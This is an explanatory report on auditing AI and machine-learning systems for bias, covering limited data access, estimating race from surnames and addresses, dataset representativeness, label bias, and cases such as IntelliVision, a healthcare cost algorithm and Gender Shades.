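Firms often offer an auditor less than the full data, citing privacy or trade secrets. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, simulated how this affects an outcome audit. They built one model to predict reoffending, using records of 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia, and another to predict public health insurance coverage, using records of 221,702 low-income New Yorkers. They trained each model on 70% of its records and used the rest to audit it for racial disparities. They then repeated the audit with worse data and counted how many of the new estimates fell within the 95% confidence interval of the original.

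The simulations covered three levels of access. At the lowest level, the auditor received only each group's confusion matrix, a table that counts correct and incorrect predictions of each kind. The auditor could calculate the group's selection rate and both error rates from these four counts.

A firm can protect privacy by adding random noise to each count, a technique called differential privacy. A parameter, ε, sets the amount of noise. In the version that Zaccour and colleagues used, the noise shifts a count by 1/ε on average, which is 2 people at ε = 0.5 and 20 at ε = 0.05. A shift of 20 would ruin an audit of 100 applicants but hardly matters in an audit of thousands. In the full audit samples, of about 7,750 and 66,500 people, every estimate at ε = 0.5 fell within the interval calculated without noise.

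Noisy totals can therefore be enough to find a disparity. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only confusion matrices when it examined a tax authority's fraud detection system in 2021, and its analysis served in legal proceedings as evidence of indirect discrimination. But an auditor who has only totals can't look for causes or try a different grouping.

At the second level, the auditor had individual records and the model's predictions, or could query the model. At the third, the auditor had records but no access to the model, and had to train a copy from a description of it. The ranges below cover both datasets and both small and large disparities.

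| Change to the data | Estimates within the original interval: records and predictions | Estimates within the original interval: records and a rebuilt model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% fewer records | 64–72% | 65–70% |
| 1% of key values missing for the disadvantaged group | 49–95% | Under 1% to 65% |
| 5% of key values missing for the disadvantaged group | Under 1% to 73% | Under 1% to 71% |
| Synthetic records from three generators | Under 1% to 7% | Under 1% to 8% |

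An estimate outside the interval can still lead to the right conclusion, so these figures overstate how often an auditor would be misled. The researchers also created the large disparities artificially, by reassigning 95% of the people with a positive prediction to the disadvantaged group. Some errors were still serious. When the model flagged Black parolees as future reoffenders 7 percentage points more often than white ones, the gap appeared in the opposite direction in over 10% of samples of 1,000 people and 25% of samples of 500.

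Removing columns to limit data sharing caused a different error. Losing weak predictors seldom changed the conclusion, but losing an important one made large disparities look smaller. This happens when the auditor has to run the model on the reduced file. To avoid it, the auditor should ask the firm to calculate its predictions from the complete records before removing any columns.

Synthetic data, artificial records generated to resemble the real ones, did worst. One generator, PrivBayes, produced data in which treatment looked equal whether the real disparity was small or large. An auditor should refuse synthetic records as a substitute for real ones. A firm could also cite this result under Article 4a to help show that synthetic data would not suffice.

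### When nobody recorded the group

The simulated auditors always knew each person's race, but real lenders often don't. US mortgage lenders have to collect it, while Regulation B generally stops lenders from asking about it for other consumer credit, such as car loans. An auditor should first ask whether the firm or another body holds the information, and then whether a sample of applicants would provide it. If neither option works, the auditor can estimate it.

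The usual US method, Bayesian improved surname geocoding, combines two sets of census figures: the racial make-up of people with each surname, and where members of each group live. Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B and 60% to A. Her neighbourhood is home to 3% of all B people and 1% of all A people. Her chance of belonging to B is then:

(0.40 × 0.03) / (0.40 × 0.03 + 0.60 × 0.01) = 0.012 / 0.018 = 67%

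This assumes that, within each group, people with different surnames are equally likely to live in her neighbourhood. The estimate is also weaker when two groups share many surnames, as Black and white Americans do, because it then depends mostly on the address.

The auditor can count her as 0.67 of a B applicant and 0.33 of an A applicant, or simply assign her to B. Both methods can misstate a gap. Take an example that uses addresses alone, with 1,000 applicants from a neighbourhood that is 80% B and 1,000 from one that is 20% B:

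| How the lender decides | True gap | Gap using probabilities | Gap assigning the likelier group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves 60% of A and 40% of B in both neighbourhoods | 20 points | 7.2 points | 12 points |
| Approves 40% of everyone in the mostly-B neighbourhood and 60% in the other | 12 points | 12 points | 20 points |

In the first row, the lender treats neighbours from different groups differently, and both methods greatly underestimate the gap. In the second, it treats neighbours alike, and assigning people to the likelier group exaggerates the gap. The auditor can't tell which row applies. In the first row, the addresses and approvals alone are consistent with any gap from 52 points in A's favour to 28 points in B's. Surnames narrow the range but don't remove the problem. Zaccour and colleagues cite research by Nathan Kallus and others that found such estimates unreliable for measuring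 disparities.

A small survey can show how far off an estimate is. If 250 applicants from each group report their group, and they resemble those who don't answer, their approval rates will usually be accurate enough to distinguish a true gap of 20 points from the estimated 7.2 points. They would not reliably detect a gap of only a few points.

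## Checking whether a dataset is representative

An auditor who has the lender's records and knows each applicant's group can compare those records with the target population. Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires "sufficiently representative" data but doesn't give a number. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) says that recent rules leave companies to work out how to detect bias. The auditor therefore has to choose a standard, and can then follow seven steps.

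| Step | Question about the lender's file | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the target population | On whom will the lender use the model? | A non-specialist |
| 2. Choose a benchmark | Which figures describe those people? | A non-specialist, if good figures exist |
| 3. Choose groups and intersections | Should women in group B count separately? | A non-specialist with legal advice |
| 4. Compare shares | How far is the file from the benchmark? | A non-specialist |
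| 5. Test the gap | Could chance explain it? | A non-specialist for a simple random sample, otherwise a statistician |
| 6. Check coverage within groups | Do the B records include all kinds of B applicants? | A non-specialist for a few features, a statistician for many |
| 7. Check group sizes | Are there enough B applicants to measure an error rate? | A non-specialist for a rough answer, a statistician if records are weighted or related |

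### Proportional, equal and adequate representation

A dataset has proportional representation if each group's share of the records matches its share of the target population. It has equal representation if every group has the same number of records. It has adequate coverage if it includes enough records of every relevant kind of person, whatever their shares. For a file of 10,000 loan applications, the standards would mean:

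| Standard | Group A records | Group B records | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 8,000 | 2,000 | Estimating how the model will perform across all applicants |
| Equal | 5,000 | 5,000 | Comparing the model's performance on A and B |
| Adequate coverage | Enough of each kind of A applicant | Enough of each kind of B applicant | Learning the patterns of small groups, or preparing for a change in who applies |

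The right standard can differ for training data and test data. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) explains that test scores indicate real performance only if the test set represents the people the firm will use the model on. Suppose the lender's model makes mistakes on 10% of A applicants and 30% of B applicants. A test set with equal numbers of each would give an overall error rate of 20%. The lender's real applicants are 80% A and 20% B, so the error rate among them would be 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%. An auditor can still use the equal test set to compare the groups, but has to weight their error rates by 80% and 20% to calculate the overall rate.

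Choosing training data can also involve a trade-off between matching a population's proportions and covering its variety. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, trained models to predict Californians' incomes from two census samples, each with about 31,000 people. One sample matched the state's mix of age, sex and race. The other favoured people with unusual combinations of characteristics, to improve coverage. On other Californians, the coverage model's average squared error was about 5% higher than the proportional model's, but a measure of how much predictions differed between white people and Native Americans, who made up 0.9% of the data, was about a third lower. The coverage model also did better in 41 of the 50 other places tested (49 states and Puerto Rico).

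The result supports broad coverage for a lender that expects its customers to change. It is weaker evidence about fairness, because predictions can become more similar across groups without becoming more accurate for the smaller group. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard also warn that this kind of sampling helps a minority only if its members look unusual in the data.

According to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), the EU's aviation regulator, EASA, expects developers to test whether their data follow the prescribed distribution of operating conditions. It also expects them to show, as a separate check, that the data include the possible pairs of conditions.

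### Naming the population and finding a benchmark

A dataset can be representative only of a particular population. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Auditing the quality of datasets used in algorithmic decision-making systems* (2022) gives the example of a dataset made up entirely of women, which would suit a tool for cervical cancer but not one that allocates hospital beds. For the invented lender, "our customers" is too vague a description of the population, because the model will score everyone who applies. A file of past borrowers could match the lender's customers exactly and still leave out the applicants it refused.

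The auditor then needs a benchmark: figures for the make-up of the target population. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out that no one can show that a sample represents a population without knowing how that population is distributed. The lender's log of all recent applications is a good benchmark for the people the lender will score. Census figures for the area it serves describe the people who could apply.

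Whether a dataset looks representative can depend on whether it is compared with a system's applicants or with the wider population. *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand…* (Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders, 2024) describes a hypothetical employer that receives applications from 100 men for every 2 women and hires half of each group. A training dataset with about 2% women would match its applicants. Only a comparison with the wider population would prompt an auditor to ask why so few women apply. The audit firm Eticas.ai, where two of the three researchers work, therefore compares training data with both the data from a system's actual use and outside population figures.

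A benchmark also has to describe the same period as the data. Galdon Clavell and colleagues tried their method on the Adult dataset, a standard research file drawn from the 1994 US census database. They compared it with the 2020 census and found that the dataset over-represented men and white people. They acknowledge the mismatch in dates and say it does not affect their argument, but some of the racial gap could come from 26 years of change in the US population. An auditor who made the same comparison could fault a firm for data that were representative when the firm collected them.

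### Choosing groups and their intersections

Nobody can match a sample to a population in every respect. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, call such a match the "universal representativeness ideal" and explain why it is impossible. There are too many variables to check, and a full match would have to cover every combination of them. The auditor therefore has to pick the characteristics that matter, normally the protected ones and a few that strongly affect the decision. It is best to pick them before looking at the counts, so that neither the firm nor the auditor can choose the groups that give the most flattering result.

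Combinations matter because a file can have the right share of each group and the wrong share of their intersections. Suppose half of the lender's applicants in each group are women, and its repaired file looks like this:

| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 4,600 | 3,400 | 8,000 |
| Group B | 400 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| Total | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

Group B makes up 20% of the dataset and women make up 50%, the same shares as among applicants. But women in group B make up only 4% of the dataset, compared with 10% of applicants.

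### Comparing shares

Total variation distance summarises all the gaps in one number. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's share of the file, p, and its share of the population, q:

TVD = ½ × Σ|p − q|

In the lender's first file, group A made up 95% of the records but 80% of applicants, and group B made up 5% of the records but 20% of applicants. The distance is ½ × (0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15, so 15% of the records, or 1,500, would have to change from A to B for the shares to match. The lender made this swap. In the repaired file, the distance is zero when records are compared by group alone, but 0.12 when they are compared by the four combinations of group and sex.

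The distance can be small even when a group is badly underrepresented. *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2026) scores surveys by subtracting the distance from 1, and labels scores between 0.8 and 1 "excellent". The lender's first file would score 0.85, although B has only a quarter of the share it should have. A file with no B records would score 0.80. Hadfield and Konya designed their scale for surveys with hundreds or thousands of categories, so it does not suit a comparison of two groups. An auditor should always report each group's ratio as well, which for B is 5%/20% = 0.25.

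Hadfield and Konya also recommend reporting the design effect, which measures how much precision is lost when an analyst reweights a sample to match the population. It is the sum of q²/p over the groups. For the first file this is 0.80²/0.95 + 0.20²/0.05 = 1.47, so for questions about all applicants, the 10,000 records give as much precision as about 6,800 properly proportioned ones. Under-representing a small group loses more precision than over-representing it by the same amount. If B made up 35% of the file instead of 5%, the distance would still be 0.15, but the records would give as much precision as about 9,100 properly proportioned ones.

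Finer categories lower the score even for a good sample. Hadfield and Konya scored seven rounds of an international survey, each with about 1,000 people. The average score was 0.99 for gender alone and 0.34 for combinations of country, gender and age. There were 2,699 such combinations, so even a perfectly planned sample of 1,000 people could have reached only 0.79. An auditor who divides a dataset into many small categories should compare its score with the best score possible for a dataset of that size. Calculating that requires a simulation and probably a statistician's help.

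### Testing whether chance explains the gap

A random sample rarely matches its population exactly. If the lender had drawn 10,000 applications at random from a population that is 20% B, the standard error of B's share, roughly its typical chance variation, would be:

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 10,000) = 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points

About 95% of such samples would have between 19.2% and 20.8% B applicants. The first file's share of 5% is 15 percentage points too low, which is 15/0.4 = 37.5 standard errors. Chance can't plausibly explain that, so the way the lender collected its records must have left B applicants out.

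The test measures how surprising a gap is, not how serious it is. In a file of a million applications, a share of 19.8% for B instead of 20% would be 5 standard errors too low, but a shortfall of 0.2 points would hardly affect anyone. In a file of 50 applications, a share of 10% would be less than 2 standard errors too low, even though B had half the records it should. The calculation also assumes that the lender drew each record independently. If it had picked a few branches and taken all their applications, the standard error would probably be larger, and a statistician would need to estimate it.

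The test is useless for the repaired file, because the lender chose the number of B records to reach 20%. Chasalow and Levy quote the statistician Margaret Hogg, who argued that only a random sample justifies drawing conclusions about untestable features from tested ones. The lender's file has the right number of B applicants, but the lender has not shown that they are typical B applicants.

Even a large and certain gap does not prove that the model treats B unfairly. Ceccon and colleagues removed some or all of a disadvantaged group's records from training data and found that this caused less discrimination than researchers usually assume. Under-representation is a reason to measure the model's results for B, because it does not show on its own what those results are.

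### Checking coverage within each group

Suppose half of the lender's group B applicants live in rural areas, as did 250 of the 500 in its first file. The lender then got all 1,500 extra B applications from a city branch. These gave group B the right share of the file but made its records less representative of B applicants, because only 250 of the 2,000, or 12.5%, are now rural.

A non-specialist can find this problem by repeating the comparison of shares within group B for location, age band, type of job and other features that affect the decision. The auditor should check the old and new records separately, because combining them can hide a fault in the new ones. Empty categories need particular attention, because an analyst can give more weight to a few rural B applicants but can't correct for having none by reweighting.

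For a feature such as income, the auditor can compare medians or use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 40% of B applicants but 15% of B records fall below a certain income, and the gap is no wider at any other income, the statistic is 0.25. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard note that most such measures handle one feature at a time, and the versions for several features usually take a lot of computation on large files.

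The number of combinations also grows quickly. Six age bands, two sexes, ten regions and five income bands make 600 combinations, so 2,000 B records would average about three each. A more practical check covers two features at a time, as EASA expects for aircraft. The largest table would be age by region, with 60 cells averaging 33 B records each. This check could still miss a gap that appears only when three features combine, such as a shortage of older rural women. A statistician can help decide which larger combinations are worth checking.

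### Checking whether each group is large enough

A group can have the right share of a dataset and still be too small to measure. When an auditor measures an error rate p on n people, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For an error rate of 30%, this gives:

| People measured | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 30 | 16 points |
| 100 | 9 points |
| 400 | 4.5 points |
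| 1,000 | 3 points |
| 2,000 | 2 points |

With 100 people, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 21% to 39%. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many people. Precision depends on the number of people in the group, not the group's share of the file, so an estimate based on 1,000 B applicants is as precise in a file of 5,000 as in a file of a million.

Comparing two groups adds their uncertainties together. Suppose the lender sets aside a fifth of its file for testing, and the model's error rate is around 30% in both groups:

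| Test set | Group A | Group B | Margin on the difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the first file | 1,900 | 100 | 9 points |
| From the repaired file | 1,600 | 400 | 5 points |
| Equal numbers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4 points |

If the model's error rate were 7 points higher for B, an audit using the first test set would usually miss the difference, while an audit using either of the others would usually find it. All three test sets contain 2,000 people, but the one with equal numbers from each group measures the difference most precisely, so equal representation suits comparisons between groups.

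False positive and false negative rates need even more data, because each is calculated from only part of a group. Loan officers approved 40% of the B applicants in the repaired file, so a test set with 400 B applicants would contain about 160 approved applicants. If the model wrongly refused 30% of those, the margin of error would be 7 points, instead of 4.5 for the same rate among all 400.

Auditors sometimes set a minimum group size. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), a study of whether fairness audits can be reproduced, reports a group's selection rate only if the group has at least 100 test records. It reports error rates only if the group also has at least 30 people with a positive outcome and 30 with a negative one. These minimums exclude the least reliable figures, but an error rate measured on 30 people still has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points.

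### Counting people instead of records

All of these calculations assume that each record comes from a different person. For one medical dataset, *Same Model, Different People* compared error rates using 43 hospital readmissions in one racial group and 31 in another, but these came from only 38 and 24 patients. Two visits by one patient usually provide less information than visits by two different patients, so the real margin of error is wider than one calculated from the number of visits.

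Deliberate copying is worse. If the lender could not find more B applications, it might add three copies of each of its 500 B records. It would then have 2,000 B records and a total variation distance of zero. The formula would give a margin of 2 points for a 30% error rate, but the file would still describe only 500 people, so the real margin would be 4 points. If copies of one record ended up in both the training data and the test data, the model would be tested on cases it had already seen, which would make its results look too good.

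An auditor can catch simple copying by counting distinct applicants and searching for rows that are identical except for their reference numbers. Synthetic records are harder to find, because a program could use the 500 real B applicants to generate 1,500 artificial ones, all slightly different, and a search for duplicates would miss them. These records may help train a model, but they contain no independent evidence about B applicants whom the lender never saw. The auditor should ask the lender to mark every synthetic record and should leave them out when counting applicants.

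### The IntelliVision case

A US case depended on the difference between counting images and counting people. IntelliVision, a Californian company, sold facial recognition software for home security systems and smart home panels. From late 2018 to early 2024, it claimed on its website that the software had "zero gender or racial bias", which it attributed to training on millions of faces from around the world.

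The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US law against deceptive advertising, challenged these claims in December 2024. In its complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, the FTC alleged that the company had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people and then used technology to create variants of those images. By that count, the company had overstated the number of faces at least twentyfold, since "millions" means at least two million.

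A count of the people in the dataset was enough to contradict IntelliVision's claim about its size, but checking the claim about bias required test results. The FTC's complaint does not break down the 100,000 people by race or sex. It relies on tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, in which the error rates of IntelliVision's algorithms differed by sex and region of birth. The FTC also alleged that the company had no tests of its own to support the claim. Even a perfectly diverse set of faces could not have replaced those tests, because the company had promised a result as well as a method.

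Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims* (2025) reported that IntelliVision settled without admitting or denying the allegations and that the FTC made the order final in January 2025. The order bars the company from claiming that its facial recognition is unbiased unless it has reliable tests to prove it. The company's test records must state how many images it used, how many different people appear in them, and how it modified them. Any auditor could ask a firm for the same three facts about its training data.

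Commissioner Andrew Ferguson wrote in his *Concurring Statement* (2024) that the case did not settle what "bias" means. He argued that because IntelliVision had not defined the word, it had to be able to support every reasonable interpretation, including equal error rates across race and sex. "Representative" is just as ambiguous when a firm does not specify the population, groups and standard it means.

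### What dataset documents record

A datasheet is a document that describes a dataset's purpose, contents and origins. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a standard set of questions for datasheets in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021). As Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard quote them, the questions cover why the creators made the dataset, whether it is a sample of something larger, how they chose the sample, and whether it is representative. If the creators say it is, they should explain how they verified this. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard also want creators to name the target population, say whether they aimed for proportions or coverage, and report a suitable measure.

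Requiring documentation doesn't ensure that dataset creators justify their claims. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard reviewed 108 papers that introduced datasets at a leading machine learning conference in 2021, where the organisers required documentation. Ten of the papers claimed that their data were representative without justifying it.

Even a complete and honest datasheet leaves an auditor with work to do:

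| Entry in the lender's datasheet | What the auditor still has to check |
|---|---|
| "For scoring personal loan applications" | Whether the lender also uses the model for other loans |
| "2,000 records from group B" | How many people these describe, and how many records are copies or synthetic |
| "1,500 records added from existing branches" | Whether they all came from one city |
| "Representative of our applicants" | Which groups the lender compared, with which benchmark and from which year |

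The European Parliamentary Research Service recommends that official certificates for datasets describe what the data contain, because a dataset may suit one purpose and not another.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders can hardly verify a description of a generative AI model's training data without access to the full training set. For a simple claim about a table of loan applications, such as the share that come from one group, a random sample can be enough. An auditor who picks 400 of a lender's 10,000 records at random can estimate a 20% share to within about 4 percentage points. The auditor has to select the records, because the lender could choose 400 that show any share it likes.

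A non-specialist can start with Galdon Clavell's *Checklist for AI Auditing* (2023), which the European Data Protection Board commissioned. It includes questions about whether a firm has documented its data sources, identified the categories of people its system affects, and set a policy for keeping a sample of its training data for auditors. If the firm has kept no records, an auditor can read its datasheet but has nothing to check it against.

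## Checking whether better data made the system fairer

The lender's repaired file has the right share of each group, but its labels are still the loan officers' decisions, so a model trained on it will approve about 60% of A applicants and 40% of B applicants. The extra records only make the model copy those decisions more exactly. The officers' approval rate for group B has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points with 500 applications and about 2 points with 2,000.

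An auditor therefore also has to check how the new data affected the model's decisions. Two sets of experiments suggest what to expect, although their results seem at first to disagree.

### An experiment with 400 programmers

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, gave about 400 machine learning engineers the same task of predicting people's maths test scores from the biographical details in a job application. About four-fifths were students at a university bootcamp, who did the work as graded homework. Another 60 were freelancers with an average of nearly four years' experience.

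The records came from an international survey of adult skills by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Each engineer's algorithm made predictions for 20,000 people who weren't in the training data, for a total of 8.2 million predictions. Everyone in the survey had taken the test, so the researchers knew the right answer for each person.

The researchers assigned the engineers at random to four arms:

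| Training data | Help with bias | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Biased sample | None | The baseline for comparison |
| Representative sample | None | Less bias, and more hours of work by the engineers |
| Biased sample | A non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased | Better accuracy, mainly from lower variance |
| Biased sample | The reminder and a jargon-free paper on correcting a skewed sample | Less bias from engineers who understood the paper, but most didn't follow it |

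Within each arm, the researchers also varied the rewards for accuracy. For students, this meant a higher or lower pass mark and more or less extra credit, according to the trial's registration, *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019). The 20,000 test cases included candidates who were identical except for gender, so the researchers could see whether gender alone changed an algorithm's scores.

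Biased training data caused most of the bias in the predictions. Better data reduced that bias, but one-third of the benefit came from the engineers working harder. Those with representative data worked longer and responded more to the rewards. Cowgill and colleagues explain that an extra hour of work achieves more when the data are good.

The reminder improved accuracy but did little to reduce bias. Suppose a woman's true score is 260 and three engineers' algorithms predict 230, 250 and 270. Their average is 10 points too low. After a reminder, they might predict 245, 250 and 255. The predictions vary less and their errors are smaller on average, but the average prediction is still 10 points too low. An auditor who looked only at accuracy would record an improvement, although the algorithms underestimate women's scores as much as before.

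Technical guidance worked for engineers who understood it, but most did not follow it. As a result, engineers who were given the guidance produced worse algorithms than those who got only the reminder. An auditor can't assume that a firm has corrected its data properly just because it gave its staff a good method.

Cowgill and colleagues found that engineers' effort mattered, but they found no evidence that women, minority engineers or people with low scores on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased code. Two men's prediction errors did tend to resemble each other, so averaging a man's model with a woman's worked better than averaging two men's. Their paper supports a narrower conclusion than *Seeking More Objective AI Algorithms*, the research centre MIT IDE's account of a talk on the experiment, which puts some of the blame on "biased programmers" as well as on data.

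The experiment covered one task and one kind of biased sample, and most of its engineers had little work experience. It is good evidence that better data can make a model fairer, but the one-third figure may not apply to a bank's data science team.

### Removing people and changing labels

Ceccon and colleagues tested under-representation and label bias separately. They used five tables of records and two collections of medical images, and trained models without any fairness method. In some tests they removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group's records from the training data. In others they kept all the records and changed 20%, 80% or all of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. They did not change the test data, and they trained each model ten times.

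The main measure was the gap in true positive rates. A group's true positive rate is the share of people with a favourable label who get a favourable prediction, or 100% minus the false negative rate. The results below are averages, in percentage points. A positive gap means the disadvantaged group had the lower rate.

| Prediction and groups | Original data | 80% of group removed | All of group removed | 20% of labels changed | All labels changed |
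|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, by sex | 8 | 9 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| High income, by marital status | 36 | 37 | 29 | 43 | 63 |
| No reoffending, by race | 17 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Low crime in a community, by race | 33 | 30 | 28 | 39 | 67 |
| Employment, by race | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Good credit risk, by age | 7 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
| Disease on a chest X-ray, by sex | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
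| Skin tumour, by skin type | 9 | 11 | 11 | 16 | 28 |

Removing 80% of a group's records never moved the gap by more than 3 points. Even removing the whole group increased it by a statistically significant amount in only two of the eight rows, income by sex and chest X-rays. Changing a fifth of the favourable labels did so in four rows.

The damage from label bias depended on proxies. None of the models for tables of records used the protected characteristic as an input, so they could single out the disadvantaged group only through proxies. Ceccon and colleagues measured the proxies as Gillis did, by predicting the characteristic from the other variables. On the same scale, the score was 0.93 for sex in the income data and 0.68 for race in the employment data. When the researchers removed the strongest proxies one at a time, label bias had less effect on the gap.

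A small gap in these tests can hide a model that has become worse for both groups. In the employment data, the model couldn't easily distinguish the people whose labels the researchers had changed, so it gave fewer favourable predictions to both groups. An auditor who checked only the gap would miss this.

Ceccon and colleagues also tested the two problems together. When they changed a fifth of the favourable labels, leaving the disadvantaged group out of training altogether gave a smaller gap in six of the eight rows than including it did. They conclude that adding people with biased labels can do more harm than good. The evidence for this is weaker than for the effect of label bias, because only the marital status result was larger than its standard deviation across the ten runs. They warn firms not to use the findings as an excuse for neglecting inclusion.

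### How both results can hold

Cowgill and colleagues found that a better sample removed much of the bias, while Ceccon and colleagues found that a group's share of the sample hardly mattered. The most likely explanation is that the two teams damaged their samples in different ways. Ceccon and colleagues reduced a group's numbers without changing what its typical records looked like. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua planned a "dataset of convenience" of people who fit stereotypes about who is good at maths, with a selection bias against women. That changes which women are in the data as well as how many.

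An invented group of 1,000 B borrowers, of whom 700 would repay, shows the difference:

| Training data | B records | Recorded as repaying | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with correct labels | 1,000 | 700 | 70% |
| Half removed at random | 500 | 350 | 70% |
| Half removed, mostly people who would repay | 500 | 200 | 40% |
| Everyone, with 300 repayers wrongly marked as defaulting | 1,000 | 400 | 40% |

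Random removal leaves the model less data to learn from, but the repayment rate is still right. Selective removal distorts the rate as wrong labels would, even if every label in the file is correct. There would be 500 B records in both cases, so counting them would not reveal whether the removal was harmful.

Random under-representation can still matter when a group's patterns differ from everyone else's. A model trained on group A might happen to find the right rule for group B if the same variables predict repayment in both. When the patterns differ, as with the smile detector that had seen too few women, more records from the under-represented group can help a lot.

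The two teams also measured different things. Cowgill and colleagues studied errors in a numerical score, which can change without moving anyone across a threshold. The other team used the true positive rate, which changes only when someone's score crosses the threshold.

### The healthcare algorithm that predicted cost

The clearest real case of label bias is the US healthcare algorithm that Rambachan and colleagues use as an example. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). They had unusually good access to its inputs, its predictions and the outcome it was built to predict, as well as the medical records of the patients it scored.

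"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" uses data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for extra help, and doctors considered those above the 55th for it. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker, on average, to get the same score.

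The reason was that the label recorded the cost of care instead of need. Black patients in the study had 58% more chronic conditions than white patients on average (1.90 against 1.20), but their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 a year against $7,540). In a commentary on the study, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus attribute this gap between need and spending to systemic racism that made it harder for Black patients to get treatment. Stoyanovich and Wood reprint the study and the commentary in the course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

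The costs could all have been correct to the dollar, so an auditor who compared the algorithm's predictions only with actual costs could have concluded that it worked well.

To estimate the effect on patients, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection. They compared a white patient just above the cut-off with a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the Black and white patients near the cut-off were equally sick. The share of Black patients among those getting extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

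The algorithm's manufacturer then repeated the analysis on more than 3.5 million patients and confirmed the bias, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. The manufacturer worked with the researchers on a new label that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of chronic conditions. This reduced the bias by more than 80% on one measure.

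The fix didn't require new patients or a mathematical fairness method. An auditor with the label's definition could easily confirm the change, but would need medical knowledge to judge it. The new label counts only conditions that doctors have diagnosed, so it may still understate the needs of people who rarely see a doctor.

### Testing the labels

The lender's labels need the same scrutiny. Testing the model can't reveal bias in them if the test labels come from the same officers. Ceccon and colleagues warn that label bias easily goes undetected this way. They advise firms to look for several possible labels and compare them.

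One way to get another label is a blind review. Suppose the auditor picks 200 applications from each group at random and removes names, addresses and anything else that reveals the group. Experienced officers from another lender then decide them again:

| | Original approvals | Blind approvals | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 120 (60%) | 122 (61%) | 1 point |
| Group B | 80 (40%) | 110 (55%) | 15 points |

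If the new officers were simply more lenient, approvals would probably have risen in both groups. The much larger rise for B suggests that the original officers held B applicants to a higher standard. The remaining 6-point gap could reflect differences in income. The new labels, like the original ones, record officers' opinions rather than whether applicants repaid their loans.

Ceccon and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no new labels. The auditor trains a model and checks whether its scores separate favourable from unfavourable cases less well when the disadvantaged group is involved. In their tests, this measure rose with the number of labels they had changed in nearly every dataset, though it barely changed in the reoffending data. They give no threshold for a worrying result, and acknowledge that it may be impossible to distinguish bad labels from real differences between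 groups. A statistician could use the measure to decide which labels to review, but would still have to review them.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

Outsiders can sometimes tell that a system has become fairer without learning why. Joy Buolamwini began the Gender Shades project in 2016 as a master's thesis at MIT, after face detection software had trouble with her face, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. In 2018, she and Timnit Gebru published an audit of software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. They tested it on photographs of members of parliament, of whom 44.6% were women and 46.4% had darker skin. The software made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

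In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit. The researchers also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. The gap below is the difference between the highest and lowest error rates among four groups, defined by gender and skin type.

| Company | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
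|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Microsoft | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 points |

Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 points at the three companies from the first audit. Error rates for lighter-skinned men stayed the same or fell slightly. The benchmark wasn't public and the companies didn't have it, so they couldn't have trained on it. But the published audit described how to build a similar one, so a company could have tuned its software to that kind of photograph.

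The results are weaker evidence that public criticism caused the improvement, because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017. Raji and Buolamwini therefore couldn't compare these two companies' progress with that of the companies in the first audit.

The audit could confirm that the systems made fewer mistakes on darker-skinned women, but not how the companies had achieved this. IBM said that AI systems are only as effective as their training data, and Microsoft made a similar statement, which suggested that both had collected more diverse faces. But outsiders didn't know what was in the new datasets, or whether the companies had also changed their algorithms or training methods, so they couldn't establish that better data was the reason for the improvement.

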